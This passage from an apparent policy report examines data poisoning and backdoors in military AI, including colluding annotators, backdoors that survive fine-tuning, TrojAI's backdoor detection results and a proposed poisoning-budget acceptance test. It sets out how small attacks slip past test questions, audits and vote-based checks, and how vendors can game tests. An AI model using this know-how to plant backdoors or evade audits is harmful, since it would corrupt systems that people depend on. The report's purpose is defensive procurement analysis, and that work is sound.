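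None of these contracts has a published price per label, and NGA posted the full request for Sequoia only on a classified website (NGA, 2024). Wages allow a rough guess at the price. Pay at Enabled Intelligence started at 20 dollars an hour when Bloomberg visited. If "hundreds" of outlines a day means 200 to 800, each outline costs 20 to 80 cents in wages over an eight-hour day. That excludes clearances, secure offices, checks and profit.

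Even an exact price would reveal little about the attacker's costs, because it is what the buyer pays.

### What a few dishonest annotators can control

An attacker who poisons web data pays for each page, edit or picture, but one who poisons paid labels needs a person, an account or a subcontractor, each of which supplies thousands of labels. Annotators are paid for every label, whether or not it is correct, so almost all of the attacker's cost is F, the one-time cost of recruiting someone or breaking into a system. Nobody has published a price for either, so a buyer can at best count how many people or accounts an attack would require.

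Suppose a programme has 200 annotators who equally divide 1,000,000 images, with one label per image. Each annotator sets 5,000 labels, or 0.5% of the total, which takes two weeks at 500 labels a day. This pace is realistic if Scale AI's *Scale STL* is a guide. It credits the St. Louis centre with 100 million annotations for the Pentagon, which is about 500 per person per working day if 200 people made them all by hand over four years. An annotator would set about 125,000 labels in a year at that pace.

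Now suppose three annotators, chosen at random, label each image and the majority decides. If the other two are right, they always outvote one dishonest annotator, so an attacker needs at least two on the same image. The 200 annotators form 19,900 pairs, and three of those pairs label each image. Each pair therefore labels about 3 in every 19,900 images together, or about 151 in the whole set. Five dishonest annotators form ten pairs and control the labels of about 1,492 images, after a small correction for images that three of them label.

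| Dishonest annotators | Images controlled, one label each | Images controlled, majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 151 |
| 5 | 25,000 | 1,492 |
| 9 | 45,000 | 5,299 |
| 20 | 100,000 | 26,907 |

With a majority vote, an attacker needs nine accomplices to control about as many images as one person could before. The buyer pays for three times as many labels, but the attack may become much more than nine times as hard, because every approach to a potential recruit risks exposure. If each approach is as likely to end in a report to security as in a recruitment, the chance of recruiting everyone needed before anyone reports the attempt is 1 in 2 for one person, 1 in 4 for two, 1 in 32 for five and 1 in 512 for nine. These odds are invented, but for any fixed risk per approach, the chance of success falls exponentially with the number of recruits needed.

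The calculation depends on four assumptions, and real programmes could easily violate all of them.

- Honest annotators make no mistakes. If they instead err on one image in twenty and there are only two possible labels, an honest mistake often supplies the second vote. A single dishonest annotator who falsified all 15,000 of their labels would then get about 1,460 wrong labels accepted, compared with about 110 among an honest annotator's images. Carelessness can thus help an attacker more than an accomplice does.
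- The assignment is random across the whole workforce. If ten teams of 20 each label a tenth of the images, two dishonest members of the same team control about 1,580 images instead of 151. Classified work probably pushes programmes towards small teams, because fewer people may see each type of image.
- Each account belongs to a different person, which a clearance makes likely and a crowd-work site does not.
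- Nobody can change a label after the vote. An intruder who took over the labelling software, or the account of a supervisor who settles disagreements, could change any of the million labels without recruiting a single annotator.

An annotator also can't choose which images to receive. Someone who wants the model to ignore vehicles with a certain marking can use only the images that already show it. If 1% of the images show the marking, one dishonest annotator sees about 50 of them in the single-label design. In the majority design, two annotators working together control the labels of only one or two, and five control about 15.

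That is one reason thresholds from other experiments don't apply here. The 5,000 labels in the example are 0.5% of the data, the same rate at which 250 poisoned pictures planted several backdoors in CIFAR-10 classifiers. But those attackers changed each picture's label and also pasted a trigger into the picture, and annotators normally can't alter the pictures. Models trained on NGA's labels must also locate objects, and the published thresholds for object detectors range from under 1% of the data to over 50%. So neither 5,000 labels nor 151 can be called safe for the defender or sufficient for the attacker without testing the model in question.

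### What test questions and audits add

Labelling companies often mix in test questions, which are images whose correct label they already know. Suppose each annotator in the single-label design gets 100 of them among 5,000 ordinary images and can't tell them apart. An honest annotator who errs one time in twenty gets about five wrong. One who also falsified 5% of the labels would get about ten wrong, which ought to attract attention. One who falsified only 1%, or 50 images, would get about six wrong, and nobody could distinguish that from bad luck. Test questions therefore limit how many labels a dishonest annotator can falsify, but they still allow a small, targeted attack.

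Test questions work less well if the attacker falsifies labels only on a rare type of image that the questions hardly include. SuperAnnotate's *Mission-Ready AI Data* warns defence customers that the most important kinds of object have the fewest examples, and that checks on a sample never look at enough of them. SuperAnnotate has an interest in making this claim because it sells more thorough checks, but the arithmetic supports it. A buyer can put most of the test questions where a false label would do the most harm.

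In an audit, a trusted expert relabels some of the images. If two dishonest annotators had falsified the labels on all 151 images they shared, an audit of a random 1% of the million images would include at least one of those 151 about 78% of the time. But with the same rate of honest error, the audit would also find around 70 innocent mistakes, so one more wrong label wouldn't look like an attack.

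Individual votes reveal collusion better than the final labels do. On the 151 images they share, two honest annotators would outvote the third person about seven times, while the dishonest pair would do so about 143 times. A programme that keeps every vote can easily run this comparison for all 19,900 pairs, but one that keeps only the winning labels cannot. A pair that falsified only one or two shared images would go unnoticed, but would achieve very little.

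All of these checks compare annotators with one another or with a trusted answer. They don't help if the instructions are wrong or if someone tampered with the images before anyone labelled them.

### Models and data from outside

A programme could vet every annotator and still inherit the effects of poisoned data from a model that another organisation pretrained.

Toh and Mullins (2026) argue in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the US military mostly rents its commercial AI and so has limited ability to oversee the models and data behind it. Their main example is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven and is used to plan operations and choose targets. Palantir owns the system and licenses it to the military. It holds data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web, and includes language models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. In March 2026,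 Bloomberg (2026) reported that the system, with Anthropic's Claude built in, was widely used in US operations against Iran.

Deleting a false web page from the platform stops a model from reading it there, but doesn't remove any copy in the model's pretraining data, which only the company that trained the model can search. The military can't calculate a poisoning rate because it doesn't know how many samples the pretraining data contained or how many were poisoned.

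Replacing a suspect model may be slow as well. In February 2026, the US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The dispute had nothing to do with poisoning, but according to Toh and Mullins, it was still unclear in October whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. If somebody discovered a backdoor in a widely used model, the military might have to keep using the model for months or do without it.

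Responsibility for Maven is also divided. A Pentagon memo of March 2026 made the Army responsible for managing all Maven contracts, and DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the memo moved administration and oversight of the Maven Smart System from NGA to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. NGA's labelling contract supports Maven's computer vision. Anyone investigating a strange mistake by Maven might therefore need records from three government bodies and several companies.

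Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are easier to control because the buyer can store a copy, test it for as long as it likes and be sure that nobody changes it later. In 2024, Scale AI adapted Meta's Llama 3 into Defense Llama for US military users, and researchers linked to the Chinese military built a tool called ChatBIT on an earlier Llama model. But a downloaded model doesn't come with its full training data, so the buyer can't check all of that data for planted material.

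Buyers can inspect every item in a public data set, such as the free one Scale AI released in 2022 to help assess damage to buildings in Ukraine. But attackers can study the same files, and several of the strongest attacks on image classifiers depend on knowing the rest of the training data or the model the developer will start from. If a data set consists of web addresses, the buyer also has to worry about who owns those domains now.

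### What fine-tuning on vetted data removes

A final round of training on carefully vetted data may fail to clean up an inherited model. Suppose a simple classifier gives each feature of an image a weight, adds up the weighted features and decides by the total. Training on an example changes each weight in proportion to how strongly that feature appears in the example. If a feature never appears in the vetted data, its weight doesn't change, however long the training lasts.

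If the vetted images never contain the attacker's trigger, fine-tuning doesn't change the weight the attacker gave it. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight at each step, but only slowly. With a learning rate of 0.0001, a decay setting of 0.01 and 10,000 steps, the weight shrinks by about 1%.

Features in real networks are less separate than this. Training on ordinary images shifts the shared early layers, which can accidentally damage a backdoor, so experimental results are mixed. Fine-tuning on a small trusted set removed most of six image backdoors on CIFAR-10, but a seventh backdoor still worked on 88% of triggered pictures. In the early experiment with traffic signs, part of the backdoor survived when the researchers retrained the last layers on signs from another country. A defence buyer does something close to this retraining with a commercial vision model.

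By the same reasoning, fine-tuning on vetted data should correct a vision model that regularly mistakes lorries for tanks, if the data contains enough lorries, much as it removed most of the planted company bias in language models. Researchers have also used a hundred or fewer well-chosen examples to greatly weaken backdoors, but unlike a buyer, they knew what they had planted.

Fine-tuning gives an attacker another opportunity. The vetted set is much smaller than the pretraining data, and cleared annotators may have labelled all of it. If the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the data, a few dozen or a few hundred false labels at this stage might be enough for an attack to succeed, and no later training would dilute them.

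### Data that an opponent can stage

Armed forces collect much of their best training data by watching their opponents, who decide what to show them. In *The Data Is the Target* (2026), Bresnick and Probasco argue that the spread of AI analysis makes corrupting data a possible military strategy. They name the United States, Russia, China and Israel among the countries adopting AI systems to support military decisions. Militaries have long used camouflage and decoys to mislead opponents, but a decoy used to fool only the people watching at the time. If a recording of the decoy goes into a training set, it could affect how a model interprets images years later.

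The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* gives the example of surveillance software that misreads the tactical features of a battlefield after being trained on contaminated terrain data. War on the Rocks says that military AI will draw on everything from radar satellites to selfies on social media, and that most of this data will be irrelevant, noisy or false. Both describe hypothetical scenarios rather than observed attacks.

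An opponent who stages a scene controls the input but not the label. If the annotator recognises what is in the picture, this is a clean-label attack and probably needs more samples. If the decoy fools the annotator, the label is false even though the annotator is honest and vetted. Other annotators would probably make the same mistake, so a majority vote gives no protection.

The inclusion probability is hard for an opponent to estimate. A sensor has to record the scene, somebody has to keep the recording, and the programme has to select it for labelling. In 2017 Allen wrote that most drone footage disappeared without anyone looking at it. If a programme labels one hour in every thousand it records, an opponent would have to keep up a display for about a thousand recorded hours to expect one hour of it in the training set. The opponent also gets no feedback and might never find out whether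 the model learned the intended mistake.

However, a single selected recording can yield many images. Ten minutes of video, sampled once a second, gives 600 pictures of the same scene. That is more than the 250 pictures that planted backdoors in small classifiers, but a model learns much less from 600 nearly identical frames than from 600 different scenes. For field data, the number of separate events is probably a better unit than the number of images, but no experiment described here has measured how many events an attack would need.

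Repeated frames can also hide the problem from the developer. If a programme randomly splits its images into training and test sets, frames of the same staged scene will end up in both, and a model that has learned the opponent's pattern will score well on the test. Holding back all images from certain places and dates for testing avoids this, unless the opponent has staged the same thing everywhere.

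Attackers can also influence training data through analysts' reports. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes plans to get better at converting analysts' structured observations into labels and to give models more of the analysts' feedback. This saves a great deal of work and uses experts' judgement. But an opponent who deceives an analyst might also deceive a model later trained on that analyst's observations, without approaching an annotator or breaking into a computer.

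## What government guidance and test programmes measure

Governments mostly advise buyers to find out where their data came from and who has handled it. They do much less to measure how much poisoning a system withstands, and neither of the two main US documents on the subject sets a poisoning budget.

### Advice on provenance and process

*AI Data Security* (2025) is the fullest official advice on poisoned data. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote it with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and partner agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. It is meant for organisations that use AI in their daily work. NSA calls it "critically relevant" to the Defense Department and its suppliers, but only encourages them to follow it.

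| What the agencies recommend | What a buyer learns from it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes, checked at download | the file hasn't changed since the publisher listed it | whether it was already poisoned |
| A signed log that nobody can overwrite | who changed which item | whether the change was malicious |
| Certificates from suppliers of data and models | the supplier knows of no compromised data | how hard the supplier looked |
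| Filtering out unusual items before training | the developer removed some suspicious data | how much poison got through |
| Evidence that a provider's filters work, such as test results | how the filters did on the test material | how much poison the trained model withstands |

Only the last row involves measurement, and the agencies present it as an ideal. They consider it "currently impractical to prescribe precise methods" for filtering web-scale data. They think organisations that can't check web-crawled data themselves should avoid it for now.

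The agencies cite prices only to show that attackers with little money are a threat. They state that 1,000 dollars often buys enough control for "effective poisoning", and that 60 dollars is enough in some cases. But the 60 dollars and the agencies' figure of 6.5% for Wikipedia describe access to data, not a successful attack, so neither would work as a contract requirement.

Two of their recommendations depend on assumptions about how poisoning works. One is to add clean data so that it outnumbers the poison. That should help against general damage but probably not against a backdoor, since Souly and colleagues reported five months later that the number of poisoned samples needed for a backdoor stays nearly constant as the training set grows. The other is to treat abrupt changes in a model's performance as a sign of attack and slow ones as ordinary drift, which would miss a backdoor that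 nobody has triggered yet.

In their taxonomy for NIST (2025), Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave aside how organisations should decide whether to use a system. They come closest to describing an attacker's budget when they argue for testing models before release, which can raise the difficulty of an attack above "would-be attackers' threshold of effort or capability". They don't explain how to measure that threshold. They also complain that the results of papers on defences routinely can't be compared because the papers use such different assumptions, and they want researchers to try to break their own defences before publishing them.

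Other official documents focus on process. In the fiscal 2026 defence authorisation act, Congress directed the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, covering supply-chain risks such as data poisoning, but left the details to the department. The Pentagon already had a 2024 manual on operational testing of AI-enabled systems and a 2025 guide that adapts its usual cybersecurity approval process to AI. Under Britain's voluntary 2025 AI cybersecurity code, developers should record where they got public training data and publish hashes of model components. NATO's revised 2024 AI strategy calls for shared testing arrangements among its members.

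Outside government, the Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) recommends adopting a "Know Your Supplier" rule, borrowed from finance, and comparing existing security practices with the risks specific to AI data. These measures make an attack harder to carry out unnoticed, but they don't give a buyer an estimate of how many poisoned samples would be enough for it to succeed.

### TrojAI's search for backdoors in finished models

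IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began its TrojAI programme in 2020 to find backdoors, which it calls trojans, in models that somebody else has trained. IARPA (2024) gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing. The trigger could be an ordinary object present only when the attacker wants the classifier to fail.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the programme's final results. NIST and its partners built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny malware detectors to language models with up to nine billion parameters. Research teams could practise on some of the models, but NIST kept the rest on its own machines and ran the teams' detectors there without internet access, so nobody could inspect the test models or adjust a detector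 by hand.

The teams settled on two approaches. Weight analysis checks a model's parameters for statistical anomalies. It is fast but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion, which searches for an input pattern that would make the model misbehave, takes far more computation but was arguably more successful.

TrojAI's main measure was the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

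| Models tested | Detectors | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, three rounds in 2020 | trigger inversion, three teams | 0.65 to 0.92 |
| Object detectors, two rounds | ODSCAN, a form of trigger inversion | 0.93 and 0.95 |
| Detectors of malicious PDF files | analysis of which input features matter | up to 0.99 |
| Language models, 2024 | the best four | 1.00 |
| Language models with weaker backdoors | the same four | about 0.5 in the worst case |

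The last two rows matter most for poisoning budgets. The official test included only language-model backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. The testers later ran the four perfect detectors on 12 models whose backdoors had fallen short of that threshold, and at least one detector did little better than guessing. An attacker with a small budget may well end up with a weaker backdoor, which can still be useful if they get many chances to trigger it. Weaker backdoors were not always harder to find, though. In an earlier round on models that answer questions about a text, the typical detector's AUC fell by less than 0.05.

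The perfect scores also come from only 12 test models. If six had backdoors, random guessing would rank all six above the clean models once in 924 attempts, so the detectors clearly did better than chance, but such a small test could easily miss a modest error rate. One of the four, BAIT, looks for a fixed piece of text that a backdoored model has learned to produce. It had an average AUC of 0.98 in a wider test on 125 language models, including three OpenAI models that the team had fine-tuned on 200 examples each, 20 of them poisoned. If a backdoor makes a model give varied harmful answers, BAIT has no fixed text to find. Reese and colleagues still call large language models a "security crisis", partly because attackers can use abstract concepts or the course of a conversation as triggers.

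False alarms were a problem throughout. A clean model may learn a shortcut, such as recognising cows by the grass around them, which can look just like a planted backdoor. The rate of false alarms matters more in procurement than in TrojAI because probably far fewer than half of the models on offer have backdoors. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models do, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 10% of the clean ones. It would flag nine backdoored models and 99 clean ones, so only one alarm in 12 would be real.

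A buyer also cannot assume that a detector will work as well on a new kind of model. When the testers ran detectors from one round of image classifiers on models from other rounds, many did much worse. Detectors worked well across different network designs, but their performance was very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. NIST warns on the programme's leaderboard that a score applies only to the data set it was measured on.

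TrojAI also tested ways of removing backdoors. It scored them by fidelity, which is the share of the attack's success that a method removes multiplied by the share of the model's accuracy that remains. If a method cuts attack success from 95% to 19% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. On image classifiers, pruning weights scored 0.52 and left clean models with only 51% accuracy. The best method listed scored 0.97 and cut attack success to 7%. But its developers had trained it on 288 other classifiers, half of them backdoored, with examples of triggered pictures, and a buyer would rarely have anything similar. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is unsolved.

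TrojAI's results help a buyer judge a scanner for finished models, but they don't show how easily someone could have corrupted the training data. The programme wasn't designed to measure how much poison an attack needs, and detecting poison in training data was largely outside its scope. The testers chose how to plant each backdoor and mostly kept the models in which it had worked. *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, a collection of the unused models, includes some that missed the required accuracy or attack success.

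### DARPA's work on robustness and field testing

DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme funded theory, defences and shared testing tools. One of these tools, Armory, runs standard attacks, including poisoning, against a defended model and records the results. This allows fairer comparisons between defences, but the tester still chooses the attacker's budget.

SABER, a newer DARPA programme, aims to build a team that attacks military AI systems under realistic field conditions. This could reveal weaknesses that laboratory tests would miss, for example when a trigger is at an odd angle to the camera. But attacking a finished system can't show how many poisoned samples it would have taken to corrupt it. To measure that, testers need some control over the training data.

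### A poisoning budget as an acceptance test

A buyer could require a developer to show that its data collection and training withstand a stated amount of poisoned data. The test proposed below, which is not an official standard, combines methods from published poisoning experiments with TrojAI's practice of keeping test material secret.

1. The buyer names the supply route, the attacker's powers and aim, and the budget, for example 100 pictures that an outsider submits to a public collection.
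2. An independent tester prepares marked samples that link a secret trigger to a harmless response, such as answering in German or choosing a made-up category.
3. The tester submits them where a real attacker would, so that they pass through the developer's usual filters and checks. For web data, the tester adds them to a private copy of the crawl, because samples on the open web could end up in other companies' models.
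4. The developer trains several models with the marked data and several without it, using different random seeds.
5. The tester reports the inclusion probability, attack success and clean accuracy, with a range of uncertainty for each. The developer then discards the models trained on marked data.

Inclusion takes the least compute to measure because no model has to be trained. If 13 of 10,000 marked comments survive, the estimated inclusion rate is 0.13%, but given chance variation, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07% to 0.22%. An attacker who wants 250 surviving comments would therefore need between about 110,000 and 360,000 attempts.

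Attack success is harder to measure because a backdoor may take hold in one training run and fail in the next. Results varied widely between runs in the experiment on backdoored agents. Testing one model on thousands of inputs gives a precise success rate for that model but very little information about the model from the next run. If the backdoor fails in all of three runs, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that it would work in fewer than 63% of runs. Ten failures in ten runs lower that limit to 26%, and it takes 59 failures in 59 runs to lower it to 5%.

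The table is an example report with invented results for a classifier trained on a million pictures. Submitting a picture costs 2 dollars, and half of the submitted pictures end up in the training set. The tester decided in advance to count a backdoor as working if it succeeds on at least half of the pictures containing the trigger.

| Submitted | In the training set | Rate | Cost | Backdoor worked | Upper limit (95% confidence) |
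|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.005% | 200 dollars | 0 of 10 runs | 26% of runs |
| 400 | 200 | 0.02% | 800 dollars | 1 of 10 runs | 39% of runs |
| 1,600 | 800 | 0.08% | 3,200 dollars | 9 of 10 runs | over 99% of runs |

Clean accuracy shows whether making a model resistant to poisoning has greatly reduced its quality, as often happens with voting defences, but it hardly helps to reveal a backdoor.

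The test gives stronger grounds for rejecting a supplier than for approving one. If 800 pictures plant a backdoor in nine runs out of ten, the weakness is real and the buyer has good reason to refuse. If 50 pictures fail, a cleverer choice of 50 might still have worked. The test also examines only the developer's process. The model the buyer receives comes from a separate run and may contain real poison, so the buyer would still want to scan it in the exact form they will use. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which a language model appeared harmless until somebody compressed it to run on cheaper hardware.

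### What retraining costs

Repeated training is manageable for small models. Wang and Feizi trained a single ImageNet classifier in 5.3 hours, so 59 runs would take about 13 days on the same equipment.

Repeated training runs cost much more for language models. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or about 2 × 10²² in total for the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 14,000 hours. At an assumed price of 2 dollars an hour, one run would cost about 28,000 dollars and 59 runs would cost 1.7 million dollars. The leading models take thousands of times more computation, so nobody will train one 59 times for a test.

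Testers can use less compute in three ways, each with a drawback. They can plant many triggers in one run, as Carlini and colleagues did with their twenty attacks, but the attacks might interfere with one another, and the same random variation in that run affects all of them. Resuming from a saved checkpoint avoids most of the training but tests only poison that arrives late in training. Using a smaller model takes even less compute, but it can give false reassurance, since the backdoor for agents worked far better in larger models.

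The most practical starting point for a defence programme is probably its own fine-tuning, which it controls and could repeat dozens of times at reasonable cost.

### When the vendor won't share its data

The tester can run most of this test without seeing the vendor's data. TrojAI's teams sent their software to NIST, which ran it on models the teams couldn't see. A vendor could likewise accept sealed batches of marked samples, process them on its own machines and let the tester query the resulting model. The tester would need some assurance, perhaps from an on-site auditor, that the vendor had used its normal filters and settings.

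A vendor that refuses to train extra models could still run the marked samples through its filters and report how many get through. Combined with the price of each attempt, that share gives the cost of placing any number of samples, but not how many an attack needs. The test would also supply the evidence about filters that the NSA and its partners would ideally like to see.

If the vendor offers fine-tuning as a service, the buyer can test that stage without permission to see anything else. Souly and colleagues and the BAIT team planted backdoors in OpenAI models this way. The result applies only to poison in the buyer's own fine-tuning data and doesn't show whether the pretraining data was clean.

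If a vendor refuses even this, the buyer has only the vendor's assurances and a scan of the finished model, and should limit the damage the model could do. NIST recommends treating models as untrusted components and designing the rest of the system accordingly. For instance, a targeting system could require a second sensor or a person to confirm what the model reports.

### Objections to using a budget

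A measured budget reflects only the attacks that somebody tried. This is a serious problem because small changes can make an attack far more effective. In the experiment on agents, the attack's effectiveness depended heavily on the choice between prose and sample conversations.

Paying a separate team to find the cheapest successful attack would help, as would a certificate for the same system where feasible. No practical certificate exists for large language models, so a pass should be taken to mean only that no cheap attack is known.

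A report that lists the count, the inclusion probability and the price separately lets a buyer update the cost when prices fall, without training a model. If the price of submitting a picture falls from 2 dollars to 1, every cost in the table halves. The report should also give the route and the date, since a new filter or snapshot changes the inclusion probability. Better attacks are harder to account for because they lower the count, so the developer has to repeat the training runs.

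States can easily afford the largest sum in the table. Requiring models to withstand an attacker with a few thousand dollars separates careless suppliers from careful ones and deters some amateurs, but it doesn't show whether a foreign intelligence service could succeed. For that threat, the buyer could define the attacker's budget as access rather than money, for example two annotators working together or one stolen administrator account. The tester would then give that access to people playing the attacker and record what they managed to change and whether anyone noticed. Even so, a programme facing a state should plan for the possibility that some poisoned data gets through.

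A single pass mark also encourages vendors to game the test. If a vendor knows that the test uses strings of random characters as triggers, it can pass by filtering them out. The filter would miss ordinary-looking triggers, such as the file path that worked best in the experiment on agents. Testers should therefore use several kinds of trigger, keep them secret and replace them after each test.

TrojAI's results suggest that it is worth keeping test models secret, because some detectors scored much better on the models their teams had practised on than on the hidden ones. NIST also limited how often teams could submit and kept a second hidden set in reserve. In the round it examined, it found no sign that teams had tuned their detectors to the first hidden set. A buyer could take both precautions and ask for results at several budgets, as in the table, so that a vendor gains little by preparing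 for just one budget.
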